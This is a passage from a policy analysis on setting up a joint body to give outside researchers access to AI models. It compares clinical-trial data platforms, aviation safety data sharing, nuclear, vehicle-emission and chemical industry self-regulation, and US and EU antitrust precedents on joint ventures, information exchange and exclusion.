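Drug companies have given outsiders much more to study through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), which opened in 2013 and provides data from completed clinical trials. Journal articles usually report averages, whereas CSDR supplies anonymised records for each patient. Researchers can use these records to check the original analysis or combine several trials to answer a new question, such as whether a drug works less well in older patients. Applied Clinical Trials' *ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com Announces Partnerships with Global Academic Research Funders* (2018) reports that 14 drug companies were in the scheme when four non-profit funders joined that year.

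CSDR's procedure is close to what an access body would need. Researchers submit a single proposal even if they want data from several companies' trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials, independent reviewers judge the proposal's scientific merit and whether the plan can answer the research question. Successful applicants sign a contract and analyse the data free of charge in a secure online workspace. The *Data Sharing Agreement* requires them to publish within a year of finishing their analysis, or to make the results public another way if no journal accepts the paper. This rule helps prevent disappointing results from going unreported, a risk that also exists when researchers test an AI model and find nothing alarming.

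Researchers were slow to use the platform at first. By May 2017 it offered 3,374 trials from 13 companies and had received 318 proposals, 163 of which had led to signed agreements. By September 2019 there had been more than 500 proposals and 40 papers, according to Amstat News' *Survey of Publications Generated by ClinicalStudyDataRequest Consortium* (2019). By about autumn 2022, researchers had sent 735 proposals since the start of 2014, and the platform listed about 130 publications. Many papers appeared years after their proposals, so the 2019 figures made CSDR look less productive than it turned out to be. An access body that reported to its funders after two years could be underestimated in the same way.

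Only 135 of the 735 CSDR proposals asked for data from more than one company, although the case for pooling rests partly on the idea that researchers want to compare companies' products. AI researchers would probably make such requests more often, because a team that finds a new jailbreak will usually want to try it on every major model, whereas a study of one diabetes drug can be useful without a rival's data. Even so, an access body should not count on every project needing five developers.

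Some of the companies left. *ClinicalStudyDataRequest* (2023) lists 11 companies and one non-profit, Wellcome, as contributors in April 2023, with 3,046 studies between them. That is about 10% fewer studies than in 2017, although companies had completed many more trials since. The three other funders that joined in 2018, as Wellcome did, are not listed.

Some sponsors appear to have moved to Vivli, a similar non-profit platform. An early list of contributors to CSDR and two smaller schemes included Eli Lilly, Roche, Sanofi and Takeda. None of the four was on CSDR's list in 2023, and Takeda now shares data through Vivli. A researcher who wants to combine trials by GSK and Takeda may therefore have to deal with two platforms, which brings back some of the paperwork that CSDR was meant to remove. Competition can improve the service, but it also lets a sponsor leave a platform whose rules it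 finds too strict. An AI developer could do the same if there were two access bodies, especially if customers gave it equal credit for joining either.

Sponsors also keep some control over what researchers may do. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* lists requests that fell outside a contributor's data-sharing policy. As of April 2026, these included a proposal to predict how well children and adolescents respond to antidepressants, which needed three Pfizer studies, and a review of treatments for fatigue in bowel disease, which needed two Takeda studies. A refusal may be justified, for example if the patient consent form did not allow further research. But the sponsor wrote the policy, so approval by independent scientists would not have been enough.

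Vivli does at least publish these refusals with the sponsor's name. It also publishes a list of the projects that have led to publications and whose data they used. This is similar to the record of models, usage and refusals that an access body would need to keep, and the drug companies that contribute to Vivli have evidently been willing to accept it.

Trial data is often old by the time outsiders can use it. For CSDR's trials of drugs for heart disease, diabetes and similar conditions, the median wait between the end of a trial and the release of its data was 79 months. A drug from 2010 may still be sold today, so its trial data is less valuable after six and a half years but still useful. The same delay would be worse for data on an AI model, because few customers would still be using a model that old.

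### Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing

US airlines supply their data much faster. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) with the industry in October 2007. Four airlines initially agreed to take part. MITRE, the non-profit that holds the data, now counts 46, which operate more than 99% of US airline flights.

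The airlines contribute routine recordings from their aircraft and written safety reports from their staff. MITRE's analysts combine them with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. Suppose pilots at each of five airlines get a few warnings that they are flying too low on the way into the same airport. Each airline might blame bad luck or its own crews, but the combined data would suggest that the approach route is unsafe. The FAA could then change the route for everyone.

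Airlines have reason to keep such data from their regulator, because a record of a crew's mistakes could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. The FAA pays for ASIAS, but MITRE keeps the airlines' data and removes details that would identify who supplied them. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, describes confidentiality and freedom from punishment as basic values of the scheme. ASIAS's *About* says that the programme won trust by guaranteeing that participants' sensitive information would be used only to improve safety.

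Smaller operators joined later. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that some business operators signed up after eight months of recruitment and after seeing how well the methods worked for airlines. By April 2019, 88 business operators had joined (NBAA, 2019). NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing* points out that a company with three jets flies too little to learn much from its own records. The pooled data can show it risks it has not yet encountered. A small AI developer could similarly benefit from research on its rivals' models if its own were likely to share their weaknesses.

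Almost all airlines take part in ASIAS, which is not what the simple free-rider model would predict, since a safer approach route protects every airline that flies it, including one that supplied no data. The most likely explanation is that taking part requires little of them. The FAA pays for the analysis, the airlines already collect the data for their own use, and the safeguards reduce the risk of sharing it. In the earlier worked example, this would make the cost of contributing far smaller than 1, so even a modest private benefit could cover it.

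Outsiders have limited access to the data behind this success. ASIAS's *Overview* describes a collaboration between the FAA and the aviation community, and passengers cannot use ASIAS to find out which airline makes the most dangerous landings. Twelve universities were taking part in 2019, but some universities run flight schools, so their membership does not prove that academics can freely study airlines' data. MITRE's analysts study the data, and the public benefits when they find a problem that the FAA or an airline then fixes. MITRE reports that its studies have led to such action, but people outside the scheme cannot verify much of this.

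Removing names would work less well for AI. Readers may not be able to guess which of 46 airlines had a problem, but they could often identify one of six developers, because models differ in writing style, price and features. Researchers would also know which model they were testing. The body could still leave names out of published reports, but customers could not then use those reports to choose between products, and developers would lose one reason to improve.

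### How far these schemes resemble access to models

Each scheme has a counterpart in AI, but none covers everything that an access body would do.

| Scheme | Who studies the material | Latest known state | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Academics whom it approves | Open to applications, but with no data after October 2022 | Independent research on one developer's models |
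| GIFCT | Mainly its members | Growing, with seven new members in 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange |
| CSDR and Vivli | Academics with approved proposals | Two platforms, with different sponsors on each | One application for several developers' models |
| ASIAS | MITRE's analysts | Covers nearly all US airline flights | Confidential government testing |

In the schemes that kept many suppliers, companies mostly share data they produce anyway. Drug companies need trial records to get a drug approved, airlines record their flights, and social media companies identify terrorist videos to remove them. Facebook, by contrast, had to assemble a new dataset and build a secure system before researchers could start. Ordinary use of a model would be easy for AI developers to supply, since they already sell it. A version without safeguards would be harder, because even a developer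 that has one for its own tests would need new controls before outside researchers could use it. To give access to activations, developers would often have to build a new system, as Facebook did.

Suppliers also stayed when they could limit what outsiders saw. GIFCT's members exchange hashes, Vivli's sponsors can refuse requests outside their policies, and ASIAS hides the airlines' identities. Facebook gave up control over who the researchers were and whether they published their findings, but then spent twenty months narrowing the data they would receive. These four cases suggest that a developer that accepts an independent board may try to recover control by supplying less data. They cannot show that control over access keeps companies in a scheme, because the industries differ in too many other ways and Facebook was acting under the threat of enormous fines.

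Lack of money does not seem to have been the main difficulty. Eight foundations were ready to pay for research on Facebook, but their funding could not secure the data. CSDR had trials available from more than a dozen companies years before many researchers asked for them. A well-funded access body could face either problem, so it would be sensible to secure promises of access to particular models and find interested researchers before setting the dues.

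The greatest difference is that data can remain useful after the supplier stops cooperating. Academics can still study the Facebook dataset although it ends in 2022, and a drug company has to prepare the data from each trial only once. A model is of little use to researchers unless someone runs it. If a developer switches off the special version that a three-month project depends on, the project stops that day and nobody can repeat the team's earlier experiments. Facebook has some of the same power, because researchers use the dataset on its server. An access body could protect projects by requiring a departing developer to keep serving its models until approved work is finished. It could also ask for a stored copy of each retired model, though few developers would let the weights leave their control.

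New releases create a harder problem. If five developers each released two important models a year, the body would need ten new connections a year, each with its own tests and security checks. ASIAS also depends on a constant supply of new data, but next month's flight records are no more dangerous to share than this month's. A new AI model may be much better than the last one at finding ways into computer networks. A developer willing to offer researchers this year's model without safeguards could have a good reason to refuse next year's, so its promise to take part would need to cover models whose abilities nobody yet knows.

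## How other industries dealt with firms that stayed out

None of those four schemes could make a company take part. Three American industries faced the same problem when they set up joint safety bodies. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the nuclear industry's body, and 24 vehicle and engine makers help pay for an institute that studies air pollution. The chemical industry's programme did not include most of the industry's firms, and its members polluted more than similar non-members.

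### Nuclear operators and one another's accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King cite research showing that shares in American electric utilities fell as a group, and note that by 2008 regulators had still not approved another nuclear plant. Industry leaders later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that within two months of the accident, many people in the industry had decided they needed a way to help each other with safety. In December 1979, the utilities formally established the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential commission, according to INPO's *Our history*.

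Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO's founding chairman said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", the idea behind the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for the utilities' support. The utilities helped write INPO's standards, promised to meet them and gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change. INPO had 27 members at the time of the NRC report, and its *Member services* now refers to more than 20 utilities.

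Members put up with close inspection. INPO executive Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output. Managers can compare their reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. INPO also visits plants for peer reviews and rates them. If it finds a large enough gap, it records an "area for improvement" that the plant has to address. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that this process was far more intrusive than anything his own agency does.

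Operators benefit from INPO membership. Place puts the cost of restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so a member that avoids one every two years saves about $5 million a year. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. These are the kind of private benefits that made contributing worthwhile in the earlier worked example, and a utility that left INPO would lose many of them.

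Leaving would also be expensive. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell a model without showing an insurer anything. The NRC also relies on INPO for some oversight of training in operations and maintenance, and the two organisations jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Ninth National Report* (2022) for an international safety convention. A utility that left INPO would therefore have to explain its decision to a regulator that relies on INPO.

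INPO keeps its plant reports and ratings from the public. As with the airlines' flight data, confidentiality encourages members to be frank. It also lets INPO threaten members with disclosure. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An access body for researchers could not copy this secrecy, because its researchers need to publish.

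Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, he thinks it had advantages the chemical industry lacked: fewer companies, less competition because of government regulation, and the NRC, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But the evidence for INPO's own contribution is weaker than its reputation suggests, because every operator belongs and nobody can compare members with outsiders. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) lists INPO as one of several causes of the improvement over the previous 20 years, along with the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and a change in how that regulator set its priorities.

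INPO now faces outsiders for the first time in decades. Nine companies were in a federal pilot programme for new reactors in April 2026, but only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Most of the dozens of entities exploring new reactors have never built one, so they have not seen what INPO's methods save. The low number suggests that a joint body can keep members that know its benefits more easily than it can attract newcomers, which see only the cost. It does not yet prove that the newcomers are free-riding, because many of them are still years from producing power, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven further companies.

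Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans for fewer Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC inspects less because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works well, INPO's threat to call in the NRC may weaken.

### Vehicle makers and a legal duty to test

Vehicle makers had a different reason to cooperate. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require them to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. Relations with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and each side produced research to defend its own position. According to slides by the Health Effects Institute (HEI), the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce science that both sides could trust. They launched HEI in 1980.

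The duty reduced what a company could gain by staying out. A car maker that left HEI to its rivals would still have had to answer to the EPA for its own emissions. In the worked example, each developer gained 0.5 by leaving the cost to others. A legal duty that cost an outsider 0.6 to meet alone would remove that gain, so contributing would be the better choice whatever the others did.

According to the EPA, it also pays half of HEI's core budget, matching industry's contributions dollar for dollar. In the worked example, a match of that size was too small to make contributing worthwhile without some other pressure. HEI therefore supports the case for combining remedies more than the case for matching funds alone.

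GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 car and engine manufacturers among the funders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The institute's own list, *HEI Sponsors*, from some 35 years later, also names 24. They include General Motors and Ford, but most are foreign companies or their American subsidiaries, such as Toyota, Hyundai, BMW and Volvo. The list does not include Tesla, whose cars have no exhaust.

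The list doesn't show how the companies divide industry's half of the cost, but each share is probably small for companies of this size. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. If 24 companies matched it in equal shares, each would have paid about $200,000 a year. The total is far below the $30 million a year assumed earlier for an access body, so HEI's experience is weak evidence of how long car makers would have kept paying if the bill had been several times larger.

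HEI separates the people who pay from the people who choose the research. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the board. The board appoints a research committee without asking for the sponsors' approval, and that committee selects projects by open competition. A second committee reviews the results. HEI's charter requires it to give its findings to the public as well as to government agencies, according to an EPA call for funding applications.

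The most famous test of this arrangement involved a study that HEI had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates in the most polluted of six American cities were about 26% higher than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on the study when it proposed stricter limits on fine particles, which come partly from engines. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team worked from the original records and reported in 2000 that the difference was 28%, close to Harvard's figure.

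Car makers paid for half of HEI's core work, and HEI still published a result that strengthened the case for regulating them. This is good evidence that they did not control its conclusions. It is weaker evidence that HEI was independent of the EPA, its other main funder, because the result suited the EPA. The two sponsors' opposing interests probably protected HEI, since neither could fill the board with allies without the other's consent. If developers were the only funders of an access body, no opposing sponsor could block their choice of board. They could recreate some of HEI's balance by letting a government or an association of independent researchers veto board members.

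The reanalysis also offers a method for studying secret material. Krewski's team examined records that Harvard could not release and published its conclusions without the records. An access body could do the same with a developer's internal test results or a model's activations. Other researchers would have to trust the access body to some extent, because they could not repeat its work from public data.

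HEI is a less useful guide to whether rivals would open their own products to scrutiny. It mostly studies how pollution affects people's health, and a finding that diesel exhaust damages lungs applies across manufacturers, so it does not help a buyer choose between a Volvo and a Ford. An access body that ran the same 400 conversations on five models would produce a direct comparison of rival products.

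### Chemical firms that joined without cleaning up

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were expected to do more than contribute money, but the programme had few ways to make them comply. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to industry figures that King and Lenox cite.

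Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures a company had to have, but not what results it had to achieve. One code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without setting an amount. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox were writing.

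Firms that disliked even these terms could stay out of the association. Nash points out in a National Academies chapter on such codes that these firms could still benefit from its lobbying.

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than outsiders. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that plants must report to the EPA. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies, so they owned about a third of the plants.

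The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by danger, based on the smallest spill a company must report. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

Larger companies, better-known ones and those that depended most on chemicals were more likely to join. This fits the theory that firms with the most at stake in an industry's reputation will pay to protect it. But firms with higher emissions than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that these firms wanted a form of insurance, because after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice.

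After 1990, members' emissions improved more slowly than those of similar non-members. The gap was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, but few firms joined or left during those years, so this second test had little data to draw on. The safest reading is that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members, and may or may not have slowed them down.

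Another comparison covered total emissions before and after the programme began. In one version of the analysis, non-members' yearly reductions increased by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, it put pressure on non-members and protected some members that had done little to earn that protection.

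The models behind these results explain only a small part of the differences in improvement between plants. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole did much better than its reputation, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

### Later studies and outside certification

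*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study with more years of data, reached a harsher conclusion. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and allowed for firms choosing whether to join, partly by looking at which ones had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

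But the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that the programme prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, put the reduction at only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

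Both findings could be correct. An explosion stops production, injures a company's own workers and attracts press coverage, so members have reason to follow advice on preventing one. Ordinary pollution mostly harms other people and is harder to notice. Members of an access body might similarly fix a jailbreak quickly if it could publicly embarrass them, but neglect a weakness that only a specialist would find.

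Critics blamed the programme's weakness on the lack of outside checks, and the industry gradually added some, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary peer reviews, which did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and must renew it every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct part in improving the programme.

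Certification seems to have made little difference to emissions or accidents. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect. Neither contradicts the earlier finding that membership prevented accidents, because they measure what certification added to an existing programme.

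The auditors checked whether a company had a safety management system, but a company can have an excellent system on paper and still emit as much as before. An access body that certified its members' policies on outside research could make the same mistake. The record of delays and refusals described earlier would be a better check.

### Which of these conditions hold among AI developers

The three bodies differed in several ways that could explain their results.

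| | INPO | HEI | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms taking part | Every US nuclear utility, more than 20 | 24 vehicle and engine makers | About 160 of roughly 1,500 firms in 1996 |
| Harm from another firm's failure | Very high, since one accident can stop new plants everywhere | Moderate, mainly through rules that apply to all vehicles | High after Bhopal |
| Cost of staying out | Trouble with insurers and the regulator | A legal duty to test emissions anyway | Little, apart from losing the association's services |
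| Government's role | A regulator that can shut plants | Half of the core budget, and a say in choosing the board | No formal role in enforcement |
| What outsiders can see | Very little about individual plants | Published research | Public emissions reports, required by law |

The condition most in AI developers' favour is their small number. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and even a body that included every company near the frontier, in any country, would probably be no larger than INPO, so any firm that stayed out would be easy to notice.

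It is harder to judge how much one AI developer's accident would hurt the others, because no AI failure has yet damaged the whole industry the way Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. Barnett and King give an example of shared punishment in the chemical industry, where the US government charged all producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not tell which companies had filled them. Investigators can usually find out which AI model was involved in an accident, so developers have less reason to fear being charged for each other's accidents.

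Competition is much stronger among AI developers than it was among nuclear utilities. A utility in Georgia would lose no customers by teaching one in Illinois how to avoid a shutdown. An AI developer that helps another repair its model may be helping a rival win its next contract. Car makers also compete hard and still fund HEI, but HEI's research does not rank their cars.

AI differs most from these industries in the consequences of staying out. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot revoke the licence of a company that refuses its tests. EU law comes closer to the duty that led to HEI, because it already requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models they offer in Europe. If regulators let developers meet part of such a duty through an access body's studies, a developer outside the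 body would have to pay for equivalent work itself. This would be a stronger reason to join than the hope of a better reputation, but only if the regulator checked the quality of outsiders' own tests. Otherwise, outsiders could meet the duty with cheap, weak tests.

Developers in other countries might still be within reach. An accident abroad can hurt companies at home, as the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did when it ended hopes for a revival of nuclear power in the United States. The nuclear industry has a world association to deal with this, with more than 120 members and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. It shows that operators in rival states will exchange safety information, at least when their reactors have much in common and nobody expects to publish the results. Responsible Care spread through separate national programmes instead. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop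 count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000, but a local industry can keep its national programme weak.

Rules on selling in a market may be a more practical way to put pressure on foreign developers. Toyota and BMW, two of HEI's foreign sponsors, sell cars in the United States, so American emissions rules affect them wherever they are based. A Chinese or European developer that sells its models to American or European businesses could face similar pressure from rules in those markets. The pressure would be much weaker on a developer that publishes an open-weight model and sells nothing there, because anyone with an internet connection could still download the model.

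Developers would have less freedom to punish outsiders than a regulator or a customer would. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can attach to a joint agreement. INPO, the nuclear power industry's own safety body, could refer its worst cases to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An access body with no regulator behind it would have to rely on customers and insurers deciding separately to avoid a developer that stayed out, because if the body's members agreed to avoid that developer, it could accuse them of a boycott.

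## How antitrust law would judge a joint access body

A developer that accused an access body of organising a boycott would probably rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US law against agreements that restrain trade. Under the text in FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, such an agreement is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a company, or up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors mostly keep criminal charges for price-fixing and similar cartels, so members of an access body would have more reason to worry about private lawsuits. A business that proves its losses can recover three times the amount, and any one member can be liable for the whole sum, with no right to make the others pay their share. A small developer that merely accepted a rule written by two large ones could therefore be bankrupted by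 the damages.

### Conduct condemned outright and conduct that courts weigh

Every contract restrains trade a little, since a company that promises its computers to one customer cannot rent them to another. Courts therefore read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without examining their effects. The law firm Holland & Knight, which analysed proposals in 2026 for AI developers to slow down together, lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output as per se violations. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason.

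A rule-of-reason case usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can then show that the agreement also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. Many cases fail at the first step, so the result often depends on whether the court applies this test or a different one.

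The same restriction can fall under either test, depending on whether it serves a lawful joint project. If five developers simply agreed to release nothing for a month, a court would probably see a restriction of output. If they agreed to keep researchers' findings private for ninety days while they repaired the flaws, the delay would serve a lawful joint project. When the project reasonably needs such a restriction, courts call it "ancillary" and apply the rule of reason.

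A safety purpose does not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Holland & Knight also cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which Washington lawyers who defended poor clients at public expense had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court condemned the boycott outright, although the lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients.

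A defendant can still cite safety benefits that make products better or easier to compare. Independent tests by an access body could make developers compete harder on resistance to misuse, and a court could weigh that benefit. The court would not accept the argument that models would be safer if developers competed less. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a promise to slow development together from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

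### What members could learn about each other

An access body that tested models before release would need to know the release dates to book researchers, and it would learn what the unreleased models could do. If developer D learned through the body that developer A had nothing new to sell until the autumn, D could keep its prices high all summer and postpone an expensive upgrade. Customers would be worse off even though the two companies had agreed on nothing. US courts accept that an exchange of information can break the law without any agreement on prices, though they usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason.

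According to Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), an exchange of information between competitors is riskier under EU law if the information is secret, recent and about one identifiable company, and if the companies sharing it hold a large part of the market. Information about the future is riskier still. The same features matter in American cases. Leading AI developers' planned release dates have all of these features, whereas last year's jailbreaks, once repaired, have few of them.

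Combining companies' figures usually makes an exchange safer, but it gives little protection in a small group. If three developers plan an average of two releases next quarter and A plans one, A can work out that the other two plan five between them. Until the agencies withdrew it in 2023, US guidance for health care described when a survey of competitors was safe, and lawyers in other industries followed it too. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. In the earlier example, where A and B each attracted 45% of the research, the body's usage figures would have failed the 25% test.

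The body would do better to pass as little information as possible between developers. Hua and Belfield recommend an independent third party for this reason, but they warn against using one to relay information between competitors. An EU court upheld a finding that AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had broken competition law by helping producers of organic peroxides run their cartel, even though it sold none itself. An access body could send each developer only the results for its own model, then publish the comparison to everyone at once. An early warning to the other members could describe how a jailbreak works without revealing whose unreleased model it defeated or what that model could do.

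Some members also own stakes in other members. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 commentary, points out that Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum. These holdings give an owner a reason to want its rival to do well, though they are not agreements to limit competition. A court would probably look more closely at what information reached such an owner, so the body should treat Microsoft and OpenAI as separate companies when it shares confidential results.

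### Carmakers that cooperated on pollution

American carmakers worked together on pollution control from the 1950s. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, to share the patents royalty-free, and to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. Such an agreement would have kept any company from gaining an advantage by being first with a cleaner car. The government said the companies had used the arrangement to delay devices they could have fitted earlier.

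The companies settled that autumn without a trial or admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, prohibited agreements to hold back pollution controls. It also restricted exchanges of confidential technical information and joint statements to regulators. Because no court ruled on the facts, the case does not prove a conspiracy or set a binding precedent. But it does show that enforcers worry companies may use joint safety work to make sure none of them does better than the rest.

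The European Commission reached a formal decision on similar conduct in July 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about a system that injects a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more fluid and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far cars should travel between refills. For more than five years they also assured each other that none would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so.

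The Commission fined BMW about €373 million and Volkswagen about €502 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel, and all three admitted their part. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone, without price fixing or market sharing, as a cartel. But it told the companies that some of their joint work was allowed, including standardising the opening through which drivers pour in the fluid, discussing the fluid's quality and developing dosing software.

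Members of an access body should therefore agree on minimum terms and never on maximum ones. Five developers could promise that each will offer researchers at least ordinary access with generous usage limits. They should not promise that none will offer more, which they could do by accident if the most cautious member asked the others not to embarrass it by going further. A rule against advertising good results would be just as risky, since it would remove a reason to achieve them. Any member could also report the others, as Daimler did.

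### Exclusion through membership rules

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) is the closest precedent for a joint body that shuts out its members' rivals. The Associated Press (AP) was a non-profit cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that collected and distributed news. AP supplied news only to its members, and members could not sell their own local news to outsiders. A newspaper could join easily unless it competed with a member. In that case, it needed the member's consent or a majority vote of the members, and without that consent it also had to pay 10% of everything AP had charged members in its field since 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have owed more than $1.4 million.

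The Court held that these rules broke the Sherman Act on their face, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies and AP had no complete monopoly. The order that the U.S. Department of Justice obtained targeted members' power to set conditions for admitting their competitors. An access body would run the same risk if A could veto F's application, or if F needed the votes of five companies that did not want it listed beside them in the published results.

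AP's system for electing directors is another warning. Members received extra votes for holding AP bonds, and 99 of the 1,247 members owned more than half of the bonds. The trial court found that these bondholder votes, rather than ordinary membership votes, controlled the choice of directors. The voting system was not why AP lost the case, but if the access body had a similar one, a rejected applicant could cite it to argue that a few large companies ran the body for their own benefit.

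Courts became more tolerant of exclusion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops ran a joint wholesaler. Non-members could buy at the same prices, but only members shared the profits. The cooperative expelled Pacific without a hearing, and Pacific called this an illegal boycott. The Supreme Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if a court finds that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something its competitors need.

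The ruling would help an access body that expelled a developer for supplying an outdated model or refusing every request for deeper access. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the body would have a good justification for the expulsion. The ruling would offer less protection as membership became more valuable. If hospitals, governments and insurers all required membership, a developer could hardly do business without it, and the body would look more like AP than like a wholesaler of office supplies. Such customer pressure is one of the better remedies for free-riding, but a body that uses it successfully should expect stricter scrutiny of whom it admits and expels.

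### Exclusion through standards

An access body may also harm a rival by judging its product. The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. One of its vice-presidents, John James, was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on the relevant safety code. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that included a time delay.

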